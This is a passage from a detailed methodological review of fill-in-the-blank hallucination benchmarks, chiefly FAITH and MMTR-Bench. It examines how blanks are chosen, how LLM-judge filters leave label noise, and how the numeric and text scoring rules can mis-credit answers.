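GPT-5-chat had the best result in the study, at 59.7%. At least 15 of the 19 models failed on 38.5% of the events. Many of these failures may come from the blanks, since the other events in a person's life often do not determine what happened in a particular year.

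### Hiding text in page images

Guo and colleagues built MMTR-Bench, released in April 2026, from images of papers, webpages, charts, slides and street scenes. A black box covers some text in the image, and the model has to restore it without being given a question. The team rejected automatic random masking and had human experts choose all 2,771 regions.

The experts followed four principles:

- The hidden text must have a clear relationship to what surrounds it.
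- The rest of the image must contain enough evidence to restore it.
- The model must need the image or the layout, so that knowledge of the language alone is not enough.
- A second person must review each item and remove it if it is strongly ambiguous or has no unique answer.

The third principle has no equivalent in FAITH. It addresses cases like the sentence about sales, where a model can fill the blank without using the evidence that the test is about.

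MMTR-Bench divides its items into four levels, mainly by the length of the hidden text. The table shows scores for Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best model in the study, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the smallest.

| Level | Hidden text | Items | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year, number or name | 401 | 64.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 | Phrase | 1,377 | 44.6% | 7.1% |
| 3 | Sentence | 893 | 37.5% | 14.2% |
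| 4 | Paragraph | 100 | 31.9% | 20.1% |

Gemini's scores fall as the masked spans get longer, but they don't measure how much harder a paragraph is than a name, because the scoring rule changes with the level. Level 1 mainly rewards exact matches. At the other levels, answers get credit for similar wording and meaning, and even one with a serious factual error keeps part of its score. This probably explains why the small model does better on paragraphs than on single names. Gemini's four scores also average 44.7% when weighted by the number of items, but its reported overall score is 41.9%, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

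Having experts choose the blanks did not remove every ambiguous one either. One image shows a building for drying grain, with labels for the storage bin, hot air and cool air. The hidden label on the roof is "HATCH". Gemini-3.1-Pro answered "VENT" and GPT-5.4 answered "AIR OUT", both sensible names for an opening above a supply of hot air. Guo and colleagues call the reasoning sound but attribute the error to a lack of knowledge about farm buildings.

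Another image shows the menu of a gaming website with one category hidden. The answer is "Simulation", but the models suggested "Driving", "Racing", "Action" and other genres. A small car icon beside the blank makes "Driving" a more reasonable guess than "Simulation". Guo and colleagues see this as a failure to read the layout, but a careful human reader might also get it wrong.

Both blanks passed a human review. People who already know the answer easily overestimate how obvious it is, so a reviewer should try to fill the blank before seeing the hidden text. If two or three reviewers independently give the original answer, the blank is probably fair.

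### Rules or experts

MMTR-Bench is no smaller than FAITH, even though experts chose its spans. But anyone can rerun a rule on new documents, while a new edition of MMTR-Bench needs another round of selection and review. A rule also makes the sample easier to interpret. FAITH's mix of types partly reflects how companies write, at least before filtering, but the mix in MMTR-Bench reflects what its experts found interesting. Guo and colleagues also deliberately limited the number of easy short items.

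Experts are better than rules at judging how a blank relates to its evidence. A rule can identify "$538 million" as a sum of money, but it can't detect that two other figures reveal the amount or that a label in a drawing has three reasonable names. A rule with a good filter is the better choice when targets have a fixed format and the evidence is in tables, as in company reports. For drawings, menus and free text, the HATCH example suggests that even spans chosen by experts need a blind check.

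The two approaches also combine well. A program can propose all the candidates, and people can try to fill a random sample without seeing the answers. Their failures would show which kinds of span the rule should exclude, and the builder could change the rule once instead of correcting thousands of blanks by hand.

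## Removing blanks that cannot be filled

Only 300 of the 1,124 masked spans in FAITH's pilot study were answerable, so a perfect reader would have scored about 27% on a benchmark made from all of them. Differences between models would also have shrunk. If one model correctly fills 95% of the answerable blanks, another fills 85%, and neither guesses any of the unanswerable ones correctly, their scores on the unfiltered set are 25.4% and 22.7%.

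### The pilot study

The spans came from the reports of nine companies in industries such as healthcare, finance and technology. For the financial experts who labelled them, at least two per span, Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.905. This statistic measures how far the agreement between raters exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the raters assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

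The correction for chance agreement is large here because most spans are unanswerable. Two experts who each labelled a random 27% of the spans answerable would agree 61% of the time. With that baseline, a kappa of 0.905 corresponds to raw agreement of about 96%.

Experts agree much less on vaguer questions. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, asked three financial analysts whether reports written by AI research tools met particular criteria. Pairs of analysts agreed 81.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.622. Whether a table supports a number is a clearer question, which is one reason to trust the pilot's labels.

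### Three models as judges

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contains the report's tables, the filing date, and the sentence with its two neighbours. It highlights each number instead of hiding it. The model should label a number answerable if the model can find it in a table, calculate it, or infer it from several entries. A number is unanswerable if no method supports it or if it isn't financial data, such as a phone number. The model must also explain its reasoning.

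The judges see the figure, so they only have to verify it, which is easier than restoring it. All three approved every blank in the main part of the benchmark, yet GPT-4.1 later failed to fill 10.8% of those blanks, Gemini 8.1% and Claude 4.4%. Showing the figure lets a judge reject a number that contradicts the table. But the filter does little to test uniqueness, because a judge that sees "$20.2 million" can approve it without checking whether another amount would fit equally well.

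The table compares the judges' votes with the experts' final labels in the pilot.

| Judges' votes | Experts: answerable | Experts: unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 276 | 11 | 287 |
| Two yes, one no | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| One yes, two no | 11 | 164 | 175 |
| Three no | 1 | 626 | 627 |
| Total | 300 | 824 | 1,124 |

A builder could require three votes to keep a span, or two, or one. The same counts give the result of each rule:

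| Rule | Spans kept | Unanswerable spans kept | Label noise | Answerable spans kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three say yes | 287 | 11 | 3.8% | 92.0% |
| At least two say yes | 322 | 34 | 10.6% | 96.0% |
| At least one says yes | 497 | 198 | 39.8% | 99.7% |

The noise in this table comes only from unanswerable blanks. Blanks with several correct answers would add to it.

For the main part, Zhang and colleagues required a unanimous vote. In the pilot, requiring only two votes would have kept 12 more good spans but also 23 more bad ones. A builder who needs more blanks can do better by running the strict filter on more reports, as long as the good spans it removes are no different from those it keeps.

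The three judges' votes also provide less evidence than three independent votes would. On the 824 unanswerable spans, 9.8% of individual votes were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one span, but they were all wrong on 11. The experts may have mislabelled some of those, but models tend to share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after the answers were shuffled between questions. Adding a similar fourth judge would therefore probably remove few of the 11 spans.

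### How noise changes a score

Let ε be the share of faulty blanks, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and g the share of faulty blanks on which it happens to match the gold answer. Its score is then

A = (1 − ε)a + εg

If 3.8% of the blanks are faulty and no model is ever marked correct on one, the highest possible score is 96.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the main part, at 95.6%. Under these assumptions, it filled 99.4% of the valid blanks correctly, and faulty blanks account for 3.8 of the 4.4 percentage points it lost. The same rate of faulty blanks could explain almost half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors.

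Zhang and colleagues treat the 4–8% error rates of these two models as a significant concern for financial work. Scores this close to the ceiling are weak evidence for that concern, though it may be justified. The true accuracies could also be lower than the formula suggests, since a model can match a faulty blank by remembering the report or by luck. Only a person who checks the blanks that the best models missed can separate the models' errors from faulty blanks.

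Noise matters much less for lower-ranked models. GPT-4.1-nano scored 70.0% on the main part. Correcting for noise in the same way raises this to 72.8%, so the model still fails more than a quarter of the sound blanks.

### From nine companies to 453

Zhang and colleagues describe their dataset's construction as automated, and the project page, *FAITH Hallucination Benchmark*, lists no human audit of the main part. The reliability of that part's 2,406 blanks therefore depends on the experts' labels in the pilot and on the filter working as well on 453 companies as it did on nine.

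If the noise rate is the same as in the pilot, about 92 of the 2,406 blanks are unanswerable. The pilot had 11 bad spans among 287, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the noise rate of about 2.2% to 6.7%, or roughly 50 to 160 bad blanks. The real uncertainty is larger because this interval treats the spans as independent, and one company with an unusual report could have produced several of the 11.

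The noise rate also depends on how many spans were answerable before filtering. Call that share q. In the pilot, the filter kept 92% of answerable spans and 1.3% of unanswerable ones, so the noise among the spans it keeps is

ε = 0.013(1 − q) / [0.013(1 − q) + 0.92q]

With the pilot's q of 27%, this gives 3.8% noise. If only 15% of the spans in another set of reports are answerable, the noise doubles to 7.6%, even though the judges are no less accurate. It reaches about 11.6% if 10% are answerable and falls to 2.1% if 40% are. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many spans the judges rejected in the main part, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

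Luan and colleagues faced a similar problem and validated their filter on a broader sample. They had three models judge 14,450 criteria for financial reports and kept a criterion only if the models agreed on all ten reports that answered the same question. They had first compared the models with the three analysts on 4,052 individual judgements covering all seven of the benchmark's question categories, so they did not have to assume that the filter would work on untested categories.

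However, Luan and colleagues' headline result is less informative than FAITH's table. The models and the analysts gave the same label in 98.67% of the cases where each group was unanimous. That figure excludes 569 of the 3,436 cases where the models were unanimous, because the analysts disagreed among themselves. FAITH's senior reviewer settled every disagreement, so its noise rate covers all the spans that the filter kept. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold" because judges apply them consistently and the criteria distinguish between products, but they say this doesn't independently prove that each one is correct.

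Error rates measured in a pilot apply only to the judges and prompt used in it. A builder who replaces GPT-4.1 with a newer model has to measure the error rates again, but can reuse the expert labels, because those labels describe the reports and not the judges.

### When the judges take the test

Because all three judges must agree, the filter removes every span that even one of them fails to verify. That judge would probably have trouble filling the same blank. All three judges are also among the 16 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so the filter may remove some of the blanks on which these three would have lost points.

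The pilot's results limit how much the filter could change GPT-4.1's score. The filter would have dropped 24 of the pilot's 300 answerable spans. GPT-4.1 filled 269 of the 300, or 89.7%. Filtering would raise its score to 97.5% if it failed on all 24 dropped spans, and lower it to 88.8% if it filled them all. Calculating the exact score requires only its results on those 24 spans, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

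The published scores show no obvious sign that the three judges had a large advantage on blanks they had approved themselves. They averaged 92.2% on the main part, where they had approved the blanks, and 92.6% on the pilot, where experts had. This is a weak check, because the two parts cover different companies and contain different mixes of reasoning types.

The filter could remove a much larger share of particular types of blank. Only 30 of the pilot's answerable blanks needed two or more metrics, so a loss of 24 spans could remove most of them. Zhang and colleagues concede that, because of the filter, FAITH "may slightly underestimate" the difficulty of the task. "Slightly" is fair for a loss of 8% of the answerable spans, but it may not be for the loss of complex calculations. The filter also limits what the benchmark can show about later models. If a new model can solve blanks that GPT-4.1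 could not verify, the benchmark will not show that advantage because those blanks are missing.

Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by using judge models that will not be tested on the benchmark. This removes the direct advantage, but the same spans may still be difficult for models from the same developer or trained on similar data. Anyone who tests only newer models on FAITH is already keeping the judges separate from the tested models.

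Experts could measure how much noise remains by auditing a random sample of blanks. Checking about 350, roughly 15% of the main part, would estimate a noise rate near 3.8% to within two percentage points. They should also check some of the rejected spans, because checking only the surviving ones would not reveal any fillable blanks that the filter removed.

Auditors can find faults faster by using the models' answers to choose which questions to check. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. Experts then re-examined the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. A question that nearly every model gets wrong may be hard, or it may have a wrong key or a second defensible answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* looked for questions on which every usable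 model answer was the same wrong option, and found 134 among 1,500 (8.9%). It treats them only as candidates for review, because models often make the same mistake. In FAITH, a blank for which several strong models give the same figure, but not the gold answer, would be worth checking for a typing error or a second correct reading. Audits of this kind cannot estimate the overall noise rate, because the sample is not random.

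The disputed spans are worth keeping in a separate set. The judges split on 210 spans in the pilot, and the experts considered only 23 of these answerable, so the set would need human review to be useful. The best place to start that review is the 35 spans with two yes votes, 12 of which were answerable. If the same proportions held, the main part would have had about 290 such spans, about 100 of them answerable. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying these disagreements in future work.

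*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset of questions that people wrote about news articles. On 4.5% of the questions, no two workers agreed on an answer even after a further round of checking. The team kept these questions in the dataset but marked them, so that users could leave them out or use them to train models to recognise badly posed questions.

### News questions with a weaker filter

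The large fill-in-the-blank datasets of the 2010s were built with less checking. Hermann and colleagues made a million questions by hiding names in the bullet-point summaries of about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 *Daily Mail* articles. In one example, the model reads an article about the BBC and has to identify X in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says."

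A program shuffled the codes that replaced names, such as "ent193" for the producer Oisin Tymon, each time it loaded an item. Without the codes, a model could answer some questions from common word patterns alone. Hermann and colleagues give the example of the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", which a model trained on the *Daily Mail* would complete without using the article.

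The only filter for answerability required the missing name to appear somewhere in the article. This guarantees that the right answer is among the candidates, but not that the article supports it. Chen and colleagues checked 100 random CNN questions by hand and sorted them by what a reader would need to do to answer them. The table also shows how many their two systems answered correctly.

| Kind of question | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
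|---|---|---|---|
| Article has nearly the same words | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence paraphrases the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Article gives a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Answer needs several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Program confused the names | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows make up 25 of the 100 questions. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 17% to 34%. Some of the 17 questions may also have been hard but fair, since Chen and colleagues put both kinds in one category.

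The eight confused questions came from the anonymisation, which forced models to read the article. Before assigning codes, the program had to work out which words referred to the same person or organisation, and it sometimes failed. In one question, a rapper cancels a show for a group that has a different code in the article. The codes also made some questions impossible for people, who could no longer use what they knew about the world.

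These results fit the formula for noise. The neural network answered 70 of the 75 sound questions (93%) and 4 of the 25 faulty ones, for its score of 74%. The simpler classifier answered 60 of the sound questions (80%) and 6 of the faulty ones, for a score of 66%. Including the faulty questions reduced the gap between them from 13 points to 8. Chen and colleagues concluded that their systems were close to the highest score the dataset allowed.

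Questions written by people have faults too. Trischler and colleagues checked 1,000 questions from *NewsQA* and 1,000 from SQuAD, a dataset of questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The text contained no answer, or no unique one, for 6.4% of the *NewsQA* questions and 5.4% of the SQuAD questions. These rates are not directly comparable with FAITH's estimated 3.8%, which does not count blanks with several correct answers.

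In *Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2017) had people check only the questions used for scoring. A program generated 354,295 training questions from children's reading material, and nobody checked them one by one. People selected 2,000 generated questions for validation and 3,000 for testing, choosing ones that were correct and hard to answer from common word patterns, with only one from each paragraph. A FAITH-type benchmark has no training questions, so the same policy would mean checking every blank.

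### Filtering for difficulty as well

*ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018, a different team from FAITH's) combined a machine filter with a human one. It also drew on CNN and the *Daily Mail*, but used each article's opening paragraphs and bullet points as the text to read. Each question was a later sentence from the same article with one name hidden, and every name in that sentence also had to appear in the opening text. A program produced 770,000 questions this way.

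The machine filter removed easy questions. The team divided the questions into five parts, trained a reading model called SAN on four of them, had it answer the fifth, and repeated this until it had tried every question. SAN answered 68% correctly. The team wanted questions that required common sense rather than word matching, so it discarded those and kept the remaining 244,000.

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the share of faulty ones, because models also fail on faulty questions. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the neural network got 26 questions wrong, and 21 of those were faulty, so a benchmark made of only those 26 would be about 80% faulty. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images and text, handles this risk with manual review. Four models, including all three of FAITH's judges, tried 2,200 generated questions. People then reviewed the 1,013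 questions that at most two of the four had answered correctly, including 147 that all four had missed.

For *ReCoRD*, paid workers read the opening text and tried to fill in the missing name without seeing the answer. Their answers matched the original on about half of the 244,000 questions. A training question needed one match, while a validation or test question needed matches from two different workers. This check is stricter than FAITH's, in which the judges see the figure, and it tests uniqueness as well as answerability. It also discards good questions when a worker is careless.

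Some ambiguous questions still passed. The team examined 100 of the validation questions and judged 6 ambiguous. Such questions can pass when workers guess. If two names fit a sentence equally well, each worker has an even chance of choosing the original, so both choose it a quarter of the time. When a third worker answered the test questions, 91.3% of the answers matched, and many of the misses came from questions where two names seemed equally good.

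The team also tested SAN, the model that had done the filtering. After training on the filtered questions, it scored 39.8% on the test set, close to the 38.5% and 36.5% of two similar models. The filter had therefore removed questions that were easy for such models in general, without putting SAN at a particular disadvantage. FAITH's filter does the opposite, removing blanks that its judges cannot verify, but a builder could make the same comparison by filtering the blanks a second time with three other judges and checking whether the ranking of the models changes.

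## Scoring the answers

A model can find the right table cell and still write the figure differently from the company. The gold answer might be "$1,230 million" and the reply "USD 1.23 billion". These are the same amount, but a program that compares them character by character would record a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by converting both answers to numbers and checking the units separately.

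### How FAITH compares two amounts

The scoring program first multiplies each number by its scale word, so "1.23 billion" becomes 1,230,000,000. It then takes the precision from the last digit that isn't zero. Here that is the 3, in the ten-millions place, so the precision is $10 million. Finally, the program rounds both values to the coarser of the two precisions and checks whether they are equal:

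round(v / p) = round(v̂ / p), with p = max(q, q̂)

where v and q are the value and precision of the gold answer, and v̂ and q̂ are those of the reply.

| Step | Gold answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Text | $1.23 billion | $1,234 million |
| Value | 1,230,000,000 | 1,234,000,000 |
| Precision | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Value divided by 10,000,000 | 123 | 123.4 |
| Rounded | 123 | 123 |

The two amounts match, which is reasonable because a table entry of $1,234 million would appear as "$1.23 billion" in a sentence that rounds to three digits.

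The printed listing of the algorithm doesn't quite follow this description. It calculates the coarser precision but then divides by p_min, which it never defines. Zhang and colleagues printed the same line in the first version of their paper and in the conference version. If p_min is the finer precision, the comparison above becomes 1,230 against 1,234 and the reply fails. Rounding would then have no effect, because both numbers are already whole multiples of the finer precision, and only equal values could pass. Zhang and colleagues' project page also specifies the coarser precision, so p_min is probably a slip. It's still worth running a pair like this through the released script, src/eval.py, to confirm which rule it applies before comparing new results with the published ones.

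The program counts two units as matching if they belong to the same group of aliases, such as "$", "USD" and "dollars". It looks for the longest aliases first, since otherwise it might read the first letter of "MMBOE" as an abbreviation for "million". It doesn't count scale words such as "million" as units at this stage because they are already part of the value.

The unit check passes if every unit group in the gold answer also appears in the reply, even if the reply contains extra units. If the gold answer is "$3.2 million", the reply "$3.2 million per share" would pass, although it is a very different claim. A comment in the listing describes the check as set equality, a safer rule that would reject this reply.

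### Too much credit for round numbers

Judging precision by the last non-zero digit can underestimate it when a figure ends in zeros. A company that writes "$500 million" may mean exactly $500 million, but the program treats the figure as precise only to the nearest $100 million. The table shows which replies pass among those at least as precise as the gold answer.

| Gold answer | Assumed precision | Replies that pass |
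|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | about $50 million to $150 million |
| $500 million | $100 million | about $450 million to $550 million |
| $538 million | $1 million | about $537.5 million to $538.5 million |
| 8% | 1 point | about 7.5% to 8.5% |
| 10% | 10 points | about 5% to 15% |

A reply of "$460 million" therefore passes when the reference answer is "$500 million", although it is off by 8%. In the Mohawk Commons example, a reply of "$20.1 million" fails against "$20.2 million", although it is off by only 0.5% and the context supports both figures.

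The reply's precision matters too, so a model can score better by giving a less precise answer. If the gold answer is "$1.23 billion", a reply of "$1 billion" is precise only to the nearest billion, and both values round to 1, so the reply passes. It would also pass for almost any other gold answer between $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion. FAITH's prompt includes an instruction to format the answer professionally, with rounding, but doesn't specify how much to round.

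How much this inflates the scores depends on how many gold answers end in zeros and how much the models round. The dataset is public, so anyone could count the gold answers that end in zeros and rescore saved replies under a stricter rule.

The simplest remedy is to fix the acceptable range for each blank before testing any model. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) did this when revising SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 collection of short factual questions. The original instructions told the grader, a language model, to accept a number only if it was correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. The same grader still graded some replies inconsistently. One question asked how many stars an astronomer could classify per hour, with a gold answer of 200, and a reply of 180, which FAITH's rule would accept, was among those that received inconsistent grades.

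Haas and colleagues replaced the instruction with explicit ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, the gold answer is 33.7738 and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 passes. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, so changing the marking rule alone could reorder closely ranked models.

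A builder working with tables can use a program to set most of these ranges. If the sentence has "$500 million" and the table has $498 million, the range can run from $498 million to $500 million. For a calculated figure, it should cover every result that the rounding in the table allows. A uniform tolerance of 1% is easier to apply but can be too strict or too loose. It would reject 8.2% when the gold answer is 8%, and it would accept $535 million when the gold answer is $538 million, even though $535 million may be the previous year's figure from the next column.

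The alternative is to require a certain number of digits and state that requirement in the prompt. A vague but true answer could also get its own grade. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a grading prompt with a category for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. "$1 billion" for "$1.23 billion" would fit that category better than "correct" or "hallucinated".

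Other benchmarks built on financial reports have similar problems. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) collected answers to 8,872 questions from MultiHiertt, a dataset of questions about financial tables and text. MultiHiertt's official grader sometimes mishandled minus signs, units and precision. In one question the correct growth rate is −1.75%, so a grader that ignored the sign would accept 1.75% growth. The researchers revised the grading rules and used an AI coding tool to help check the results against the original reports. They found both correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct. They also dropped 377 questions (4.2%) whose answers they could not determine reliably. FAITH avoids the problem with signs by asking for a positive value.

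### Right digits, wrong scale

Zhang and colleagues identify scale errors as one of the most significant patterns in their results. In these errors, the model gives the right number but omits its magnitude, for example by answering "$150" when the gold answer is "$150 million". They calculate that correcting this error alone would raise Llama-3.3-70B's "value accuracy" from 37.0% to 57.7%.

The gain from 37.0% to 57.7% seems to start from the wrong figure. Llama's overall score, which requires both the value and the unit to be right, is 37.0%, while its value score is 40.9%. The 57.7% cannot be an overall score if only the scale changes, because Llama got the unit right on only 42.5% of blanks. The gain is therefore probably from 40.9% to 57.7%, or 16.8 points instead of 20.7. That is still about 400 blanks, more than a quarter of those where Llama's value was wrong.

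Whether "$150" is a hallucination is less clear. In the sentence, it makes a false claim about the company, which fits the definition of intrinsic hallucination, and a program that copies the number into a spreadsheet will record a value that is too small by a factor of a million. But the table does contain "150" under a heading such as "in millions", so the model may have copied the cell correctly and left out the scale. A human reader would usually notice that a large company didn't earn $150. "$150 billion" is worse because it gives a scale that contradicts the table, and fewer readers would notice the error.

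The tester can help separate these cases with a second run that asks for the scale in its own field, with the same choices for every blank. *TAT-QA* (2021), an earlier set of questions on financial tables and text, treats scale as a separate prediction with five options: none, thousand, million, billion and percent. *Answering Numerical Reasoning Questions in Table-Text Hybrid Contents* (2022) reports that a baseline system trained for this task chose the right option in 92.2% of test cases. When the correct scale is million, a chat model that picks "million" from the options but leaves it out of a free reply has a formatting problem, while one that picks "thousand" has misread the table.

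FAITH doesn't separate scale errors from other numerical mistakes, since both lower the value score. It does report value and unit separately, and the three published scores are enough to work out how often each was wrong. The table gives percentages for the main part of the benchmark.

| Model | Both right | Only number right | Only unit right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
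| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Mistral-small-24B | 45.6 | 18.6 | 7.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 53.6 |

Claude leads overall, but Gemini gets the number right more often (97.8% against 95.8%). Nearly three quarters of Gemini's failures are correct numbers with a missing or wrong unit. The overall score therefore doesn't show that Gemini may be the better model for reading tables.

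Gemini's 97.8% is also higher than the 96.2% ceiling that the pilot's noise rate would imply. Either a smaller share of blanks is faulty than in the pilot, or Gemini matched the expected answers for some faulty blanks through memory, luck or the generous rounding.

The unit scores need some caution. Llama gave the right unit for 95.3% of the pilot's blanks but only 42.5% in the main part, and Mistral-small-24B fell from 97.7% to 53.4%. Both parts use the same section of the same kind of report, and a model that recognises dollars in nine companies' reports is unlikely to miss them in the next 453. Much of the drop therefore probably reflects how the models wrote their answers or how the program extracted them. Zhang and colleagues do not explain it. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether Llama's 53.6% in the last column consists of invented figures or of answers that the program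 couldn't use.

### Phrases, sentences and paragraphs

Numbers are easy to score because a program can check whether two are equal. For longer spans, Guo and colleagues combine several measures in MMTR-Bench, where models restore text hidden in page images.

Exact match gives credit only for the original wording. It never rewards a wrong answer, but it fails every paraphrase, so Guo and colleagues use it only for short items such as years and names. Even there, they soften it with edit similarity, which is based on the number of characters one would have to change:

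score = 0.7 × exact match + 0.3 × edit similarity

Edit similarity counts only if it is at least 0.5. Giving credit for similar characters makes sense for a misspelled name, but not for figures. If the gold answer is 2024, a reply of "2023" has three of four characters right and earns 0.225. If the gold answer is "$1,230 million", the wrong reply "$1,280 million" would earn 0.28, while the correct reply "USD 1.23 billion" would earn only 0.17.

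For phrases and longer texts, Guo and colleagues combine two other measures. Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that the gold answer and the reply share in the same order, allowing for gaps. Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close the two lists are. Its weight rises from 30% for phrases to 60% for sentences and 80% for paragraphs, since a longer text can express the same idea in more ways.

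Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. Suppose the gold answer is "Revenue increased to $538 million because of higher prices". One reply changes "increased" to "decreased", and another correctly paraphrases the answer as "Higher prices lifted sales to $538 million". The table uses an assumed embedding similarity of 0.90 for both, which is plausible because all three sentences are about the same topic.

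| Measure | False reply ("decreased") | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Rouge-L | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Embedding similarity (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Combined score for a sentence | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| After a correct factual check | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The last row shows why Guo and colleagues added a factual check. They ask a language model, Qwen3.5, to answer yes or no to whether the reply contains a key factual error. If it does, the reply keeps only 20% of its score when the masked span is a phrase, 30% when it is a sentence and 35% when it is a paragraph. Otherwise the score is unchanged.

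In this example, the check ranks the two replies correctly. But a false sentence still scores 0.27, so the average score can't be converted into a hallucination rate. A model with an average of 0.30 might have written mostly false sentences that resemble the originals, or true ones in very different words. The share of replies that fail the factual check is more informative for a hallucination benchmark, and a builder can report it next to the similarity score instead of multiplying the two.

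### When the judge needs checking

The factual check agreed with people on 91 of 100 random samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 84% to 95%. The 91% also includes agreement by chance, which a kappa statistic would correct for.

The nine disagreements matter most if they favour particular models. Four of the twelve model configurations in the published results are versions of Qwen3.5, which is also the judge. It may accept answers phrased like its own more readily, and 100 samples are too few to tell whether it does. As with FAITH's answerability filter, it would be safer to use a model that isn't also being tested.

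Small changes in a judge's instructions can have large effects. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean set of factual questions, first used a prompt that led the judge to label too many wrong answers "not attempted", especially irrelevant or garbled ones. Adding examples of these mistakes to the prompt raised the judge's agreement with human experts on the distinction between "not attempted" and "incorrect" from 75.27% to 97.58%. Both figures come from the output of a single model, so the new prompt may do less well on others.

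Judges also apply different definitions of "not attempted". Under the grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), an answer gets this grade if it is too vague to make a factual claim. Under the prompt in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, the grade is mainly for refusals, missing answers and admissions of ignorance. A reply such as "Reserves remained substantial" could therefore be graded as not attempted under the first prompt and as an error under the second.

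Asking a model to judge the same thing repeatedly does not replace human checks. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, one model revised its answers to the MultiHiertt questions while a stronger model scored them. Of the answers accepted after scores of at least 0.95 in five consecutive rounds, 5.72% were wrong. The stronger model's task was harder than a benchmark judge's because it couldn't see the gold answers, but its errors persisted from one round to the next.

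The same paper proves that the number of expert evaluations needed to certify such a system grows with the inverse square of the margin between its error rate and the permitted limit. This also applies to certifying a judge. If the limit is 10%, certifying a judge with a 9% error rate takes roughly 25 times as many human verdicts as certifying one with a 5% error rate.

Human checks of a judge's accuracy also go out of date sooner than gold answers, because a judge's error rate depends on the replies it scores. A newer model may make subtler mistakes or write in a style that the judge scores incorrectly, so people have to check a fresh sample. A FAITH-type benchmark avoids these repeated checks as long as it masks only numbers and a fixed rule can score the answers.

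## What a wrong answer shows

FAITH counts every failed match as a hallucination. Some are inventions, but a model can also read the wrong row, miscalculate, or give a correct figure that differs from a faulty gold answer. The published results are detailed enough to separate some of these cases.

### FAITH's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on both parts of the benchmark. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token each time, and had each model write out its reasoning before its answer. Models had up to three attempts to give a reply in valid JSON, the structured format the prompt requires.

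The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models, in percent.

| Model | Pilot study | Main part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 95.6 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0 | 91.9 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 64.7 | 81.3 | +16.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 31.3 | 70.0 | +38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 47.5 | +20.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.0 | 37.0 | −19.0 |
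| Gemma-3-12B | 32.0 | 15.2 | −16.8 |

The best models scored about the same in the pilot study and the main part, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the benchmark is robust. But the scores of lower-ranked models changed too much to be explained by chance, which would rarely move a score on 300 independent blanks by more than six points. Llama-3.3-70B scored twice as high as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in the pilot study but ten points lower in the main part.

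The mix of blanks doesn't explain these changes, because GPT-4.1-nano went from 36.8% to 71.8% on direct lookups alone. The answerability filter doesn't explain them either. It removed 8% of the pilot's answerable blanks, and even if GPT-4.1-nano had failed on all of them, removing them would have raised its score only from 31.3% to 34.0%.

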